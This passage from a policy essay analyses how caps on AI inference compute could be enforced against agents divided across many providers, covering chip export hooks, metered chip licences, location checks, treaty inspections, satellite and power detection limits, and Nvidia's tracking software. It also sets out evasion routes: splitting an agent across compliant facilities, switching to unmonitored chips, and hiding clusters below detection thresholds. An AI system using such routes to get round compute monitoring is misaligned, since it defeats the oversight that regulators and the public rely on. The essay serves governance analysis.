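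Electricity also limits where an operator could put a very large share. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the agent at twice the cap would use roughly 0.8 gigawatts. One of three equal shares would need 0.28 gigawatts, or about 14% of what all British data centers use. A small country with no cap and a weak grid could not supply that much power at short notice. Each of 201 equal shares would need about 4 megawatts, which many countries can supply. Newer chips need less power for the same speed.

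Tan reports that the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. These reservations make it harder for a newcomer to find chips there this year, but the new data centers will make it easier to move there later. Some of the data centers will belong to American providers, so a cap that applied to a provider's operations in every country would cover them.

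### Chips from other suppliers

Control over chips is the most powerful of the five hooks at present because the industry has few suppliers. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. The factories depend on machines from a few countries, and the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict China's access to them. American export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A cap based on this hook could reach a data center even if its owner, customer and location were all foreign.

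This basis for jurisdiction doesn't cover chips that don't depend on those suppliers. Text messages between workers are the same whichever chips produce them, so an operator could run one share of the work on Chinese chips and the others on Nvidia's. If a supplier country counted only the work done on its own chips, the agent at twice the cap would have to run half its work on other chips. That would take about 297,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese hardware at 34% utilization.

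An operator would struggle to find that many outside China. Tan describes a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. But the shortage may not last, since the Chinese government is pushing its technology companies to use domestic chips, and each new American restriction gives China's chip industry another reason to expand. The shortage would also matter far less under a lower cap of 10^17 FLOP/s, because the operator would need only about 300 H100-equivalents of Chinese chips.

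Host countries might also respond by buying different chips. A data center in Malaysia that has to investigate who owns each customer because its chips are American may prefer Chinese chips without that duty. If many data centers switched, the supplier country would lose authority over the sites operators were most likely to move to. Its remaining authority there would cover only the chips it had already sold, which become less useful each year.

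For these reasons, Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that the United States can pull only once. This slightly overstates the problem, because governments can tighten and relax licences repeatedly, as the United States has done with China. But each use encourages buyers to find another supplier.

### Moving away from a cap

Critics of national AI rules often argue that a ban in one country only moves the work to another. Dividing an agent makes such a move easier. A manufacturer that leaves a country has to move its factory and find new workers, but the operator in the earlier example only has to replace one share of the agent. Its staff can stay in country A and read the results over the internet.

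The usual reply is that a few countries control things the operator needs. It may be able to leave A, but it still wants A's chips, customers, investors and models. The United States relies on this in the November rule. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip controls or sanctions on the companies involved. BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the transactions.

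Which argument is right depends mainly on who adopts the cap. If Norway adopted one alone, it could stop shares in its own data centers and punish its own companies, but an operator like ByteDance would rent elsewhere. The EU could do more, because companies want to sell to its 450 million people and the most advanced chip-making machines come from the Netherlands. The United States could use all five hooks, but a cap that bound American companies and not Chinese ones would be hard to defend in Congress, especially while Chinese companies were making their own chips.

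Countries with caps could adapt an approach from the global minimum tax, which many countries have adopted since 2024. Under that tax, a parent company's country can collect extra tax when a foreign subsidiary pays less than 15%. If the parent's country doesn't collect it, other countries where the group operates may be able to. A tax haven therefore gains less by offering a low rate, even if it never agreed to the minimum. A group of countries with caps could similarly make each operator's home country responsible for the operator's worldwide inference total. If the home country refused, the countries that supply the operator's chips or buy its outputs could step in.

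The same comparison shows the danger of leaving out a powerful country. In early 2026, the United States won an exemption from the main parts of the minimum tax for multinationals with American parent companies. If it took the same position on inference caps, the other countries would be trying to restrict the world's largest AI companies without help from the country that hosts most of their chips.

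A law with wide reach also depends on foreign companies being willing to obey it. The EU and China both have blocking laws, which can forbid companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions or restrictions. A country that wanted to attract AI business could pass a blocking law aimed at caps, making it illegal for its data centers to report to A. A provider there would then have to break one country's law or the other's. It would probably obey the country that could harm it more, which may well be the United States if its data center is full of Nvidia chips.

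A large AI developer is likely to be easier for a law to reach than an operator set up to evade a cap. The developer has offices, famous employees and paying customers in the countries most likely to regulate it, and it might lose more by moving than it would gain from a faster agent. An operator using a public model could start a company in C, rent chips there and never sell anything in A. It would still need a lot of money and scarce chips to exceed a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, but not to exceed one of 10^17.

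Driving such operators away can also make them harder to monitor. Tan points out that American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI developers through their use of American clouds, and says Congress should weigh this before cutting off access. Similarly, if a country with a cap can see an oversized agent's records at home, a strict ban may push the agent to a place where the country can't see them. This could justify starting with a reporting requirement and adding the hard limit once other major countries had agreed to adopt it.

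The five hooks are weakest against another government. A capping country would have no company to fine and no shipment to stop if another state designed its own chips, ran them in its own data centers and used the results for its own research. The capping country could still threaten trade sanctions, but only if it knew the agent existed, which would require intelligence gathering or an agreement that let inspectors in.

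## Metering chips and inspecting facilities instead of customers

An inspector in a data center, or a meter inside a chip, can measure computing without relying on what providers or customers report. This matters most for rival states and for companies that run agents on their own chips. But a measurement at one site does not show which computing elsewhere belongs to the same agent.

### Controls built into chips

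*Keep the Future Human* proposes several controls that depend on a secret key inside each chip. The chip signs its messages with the key, so a remote supervisor, which Aguirre calls a governor, can tell which chip sent them. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chip, though several organisations could share the job.

| Control | How it works | Effect on a divided agent |
|---|---|---|
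| location check | the governor times a signed reply from the chip | shows which country's cap applies, but not who is using the chip |
| list of permitted connections | the chip exchanges data only with the chips on its list | little, if one server can hold the whole model |
| speed limit | the model cannot run faster than a set speed | slows each worker, but does not limit the number of workers |
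| metered licence | the chip stops after a set amount of time, operations or tokens unless the governor renews its licence | can stop the whole agent, if all its chips draw on one operator's allowance |

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip's reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the governor's station sent its question, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Timings from several stations narrow down the position.

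Connection lists target training, which needs fast links between large numbers of chips. If each H100 could connect only to the other seven in its server, the example model, with 100 billion parameters, would still fit on those eight chips. The workers could send text to other sites through the server's CPU and network card, and a governor couldn't block that route without also cutting off ordinary chatbot services.

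A connection list would restrict very large models more than smaller ones. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB at 16-bit precision, while eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. An operator could store the parameters at 4-bit precision, which would reduce the model to 500 GB but leave little room for caches.

A limit on each model's speed would slow a long chain of reasoning no matter how many providers the operator used. If workers wrote 50 tokens a second instead of 100, a chain of 3.6 million tokens would take 20 hours instead of ten. That addresses Aguirre's concern about systems that think much faster than people. But the operator could recover the lost output by running twice as many workers, so a speed limit does little about very large groups of agents.

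### Licences tied to one operator

Whether metering stops a divided agent depends on who holds the licence. If the governor licenses each chip separately, the agent running at twice the cap can continue on about 595,000 valid licences. If all those chips draw on one allowance in the operator's name, the cap limits them to 3.6 × 10^23 operations an hour. The agent would use that up in 30 minutes, and its chips at every provider would then stop for the rest of the hour. With one-minute allowances, it would run for 30 seconds and stop for 30.

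The governor would need a large and very reliable system. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each one renewed its licence every minute, the governor would receive about 340,000 requests a second. Hourly renewal would reduce that to about 5,600 but would allow longer bursts above the cap.

Metering doesn't remove the need for KYC checks either. Rented chips change tenants, so the provider has to link each meter reading to a customer, and a shell company could get its own allowance. When customers share a hosted model, the provider also has to divide the count among them. A single allowance for a whole company would restrict its unrelated agents together. To avoid that, the governor would have to give each agent its own allowance and trust the company to declare which workers belonged to which agent.

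Unlike provider reports, a metered licence applies wherever the chip is. It covers chips the operator owns, and chips in a country without a cap, as long as the governor can refuse to renew their licences.

### Monitoring every cluster above 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues consider remote monitoring too easy to bypass, so their draft treaty initially relies on inspectors. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. A cluster of slower chips would also count if it had more than 1,280 GB of memory in total. The government would register the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and normally give 14 days' notice before moving any.

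Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and network monitoring, and could rerun declared work. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the facility would have to switch them off.

The draft also forbids governments from breaking up clusters to escape monitoring. Governments may not link chips outside declared facilities into a larger network or rotate those chips among sites to defeat inspectors. The rule is much like a compute-structuring offence, except that it binds governments and applies to hardware.

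Scher and colleagues chose the limit with training in mind. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the amount above which the treaty bans a training run. But the same chips could run about 24 of the example workers at 34% utilization, so three unmonitored clusters could have hosted the team that wrote the first Fermat proof. Running one team across all three would breach the treaty, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster. If the workers sent a tenth of their output to other sites, though, the traffic would be only about 20,000 bits a second, roughly a third of an ordinary digital phone call.

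Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures" than their plan, which concentrates on training. It is easier for inspectors to detect that someone is creating a new model than that an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult inference would be to monitor. An inference cap would be easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors would measure the speed of the work without judging its purpose. But they would also have to establish which pieces of work belonged together.

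Suppose every facility is under inspection and the agent at twice the cap occupies about 3,000 H100s in each of 201 facilities. The inspectors at each site could count the chips, measure their activity and confirm that they were running a permitted model, but none of this would link the site to the other 200. The treaty's article on chip use lists workload declarations by the company running each facility but doesn't mention naming tenants. If the declarations named each tenant and its FLOP/s, the treaty's central body could add up the shares across facilities.

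Full monitoring would then fix a serious weakness of provider reports. In the earlier five-provider example, two missing reports were enough to hide the breach. If inspectors had access to every facility, an operator couldn't evade the cap just by finding two uncooperative providers.

### The six verification layers

Baker and colleagues distinguish declared from undeclared uses of computing. For declared uses, inspectors check that models and outputs came from the work the operator described, and that both follow the rules. For undeclared uses, inspectors look for unexplained computing in known data centers, and for hidden data centers or large collections of chips spread over many places.

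Their working paper describes six layers of verification and draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| security features in chips | records of what each chip has done | unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| taps on the network between chips | whether the traffic matches the declared work | designs need development, and the strongest need new hardware |
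| power meters and other sensors | whether declared work accounts for all the computing | unsolved technical problems, and the checks need separate trusted clusters |
| whistleblower programs | what employees know | depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| interviews with employees | inconsistencies in their accounts | depends on how well they can lie |
| national intelligence | intercepted messages, informants and other secret sources | uncertain effectiveness, and hard for other countries to check |

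The first three layers remain technically unproven. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that evaders could get around these layers until research advances substantially. Governments could use the other three with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Whistleblowers are less likely to expose a divided agent than other large secret projects, where each extra site usually means more people who might talk. Staff at the 201 facilities may know only that they have an ordinary tenant, so interviewing all of them could reveal less than interviewing one engineer who runs the main coordinator. A reward for whistleblowers among the operator's own employees is probably the most useful of the six layers that governments could adopt now.

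The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. This includes a permanent agent, but not necessarily one that exceeds the cap for a day, and not a 300-chip agent under a cap of 10^17 FLOP/s.

Small violations can also add up to a large one. Suppose sensors can account for only 95% of a facility's computing. A data center with 100,000 H100s could then hide 5,000 of them, and 60 such data centers could hide enough to exceed Aguirre's cap. Few companies have that many data centers, but a government might be able to organise the evasion. Five per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips is about a million, and the workers running on them would need to exchange only text.

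### Where enforcement breaks down

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how enforcement changes as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations in monitored facilities, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden chips. The "enforcement breaking point" is the threshold at which a policy no longer accomplishes its task.

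They expect finding hidden chips to fail first, because smaller hidden facilities are harder to distinguish from other buildings. Keeping track of new and known chips gets more expensive at lower thresholds but remains possible, because only a few manufacturers make new chips and inspectors can monitor each known chip individually.

| H100-equivalents in a facility | What could reveal it from above | Facilities needed for the agent at twice the cap |
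|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | very large buildings and cooling equipment | 6 |
| 10,000 | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 60 |
| 1,000 | air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | about 600 |
| 100 | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | about 6,000 |

Satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier recognised every data center above that size but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But the test did not involve deliberate concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if an operator disguised the buildings.

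Electricity records have a similar limit. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 use more than a tenth of a megawatt, but millions of other businesses use comparable amounts of electricity.

Sales records and company documents cover more of the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s running one agent, they could perform 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than three times the cap. They probably have many owners, so this is an upper limit and not evidence of a hidden agent.

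Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers, which uses satellite images, permits and company documents, covers only 15% of the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten are too optimistic about monitored facilities when the agreement is an inference cap. They consider monitoring solved if no monitored facility violates the agreement, but an operator could divide an agent among facilities that each comply. That operator could rent the capacity openly, so it wouldn't need to hide a building.

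Hidden buildings matter more under a low cap, because the hardware needed to exceed it is easier to hide. If the cap is 10^17 FLOP/s, an agent just above it needs about 300 H100s, which would fit in three or four containers. Miotti and colleagues' plan would require a licence at the same speed, so its threshold falls in the range where physical detection works worst.

### Location and metering features in 2026

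Location checks are much closer to wide use than metering. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes that governments could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It favours using timed messages to check location and physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It warns that these systems have significant shortcomings, and recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

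Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software estimates where chips are from server readings and message delays, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That number is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count of frontier chips.

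Nvidia gave no start date, and CSET puts location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city with many data centers just across a narrow strait.

The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved attaching it to the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but it was not yet law.

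The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic" on-site audits as one option. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Inspections for a divided agent should be too, because its operator could pause one part or move that part's work elsewhere much faster than anyone could move the chips.

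The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its later announcement suggests that at least basic location checks are practical.

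These measures are meant to detect smuggling, so a chip in its approved location would pass whether it was running a whole agent or a small part of one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no usable metering as of April 2026, and neither the bill nor Nvidia's announcement would create an allowance for each operator.

Nvidia may already be collecting information that could help to identify customers who split their use across providers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Because it supplies hundreds of providers, Nvidia could notice the same customer on five lists, which none of those five providers could do alone. But the lists would show planned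 capacity instead of actual use, and a shell company would still appear under its own name.

### Surveillance, power and older chips

Critics of chip controls worry about surveillance. Aguirre replies that the rules would affect only a few large companies, and that governors could receive usage readings without seeing models or data. Outsiders could be allowed to inspect the monitoring software to check what it recorded. Baker and colleagues also recommend technologies that keep the underlying data confidential, and would limit verification to large-scale computing.

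Those replies support a training limit better than a cap on divided agents. To add up an agent's shares, the governor needs to know which customer is using each chip and how much work the chip is doing. A high cap would limit this tracking to a few very large customers, but the 16-H100 rule would extend it to many small companies and universities. Scher and colleagues suggest that small clusters could move into larger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. They don't consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way.

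Anyone who can renew a licence can also refuse to, and could use that power to shut down a competitor or an unfriendly country's AI services. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors. Stopping a chip takes three refusals if any three of five governors can renew its licence, but only one if all five have to sign. Requiring fewer signatures protects users from arbitrary shutdowns, but it also lets an agent get licensed above the cap with fewer friendly governors.

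The treaty's executive council would begin with the United States and China, and both would have to agree to its proactive decisions. Neither country could use the council to shut down the other's chips, but either could block action against its own companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the system for authoritarian purposes. They argue that the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a serious argument for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it only weakly supports applying the same controls to today's agent teams.

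The remaining objection is that existing chips may lack secure controls. Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version, and compares this to Apple's ability to remotely lock a stolen phone. But a phone lock protects the phone's owner, while a chip meter has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and may be a government. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring, and note that an owner could refuse to install an update. They expect secure mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, though retrofitting chips that governments had already located might take only one or two years.

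Inspectors and external sensors could cover the older chips in the meantime. The agent at twice the cap needs only about 3% as many chips as Epoch AI counted, so a small unmetered remainder could be enough to run it if one operator assembled those chips. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the remainder would shrink quickly once every new chip had a meter.
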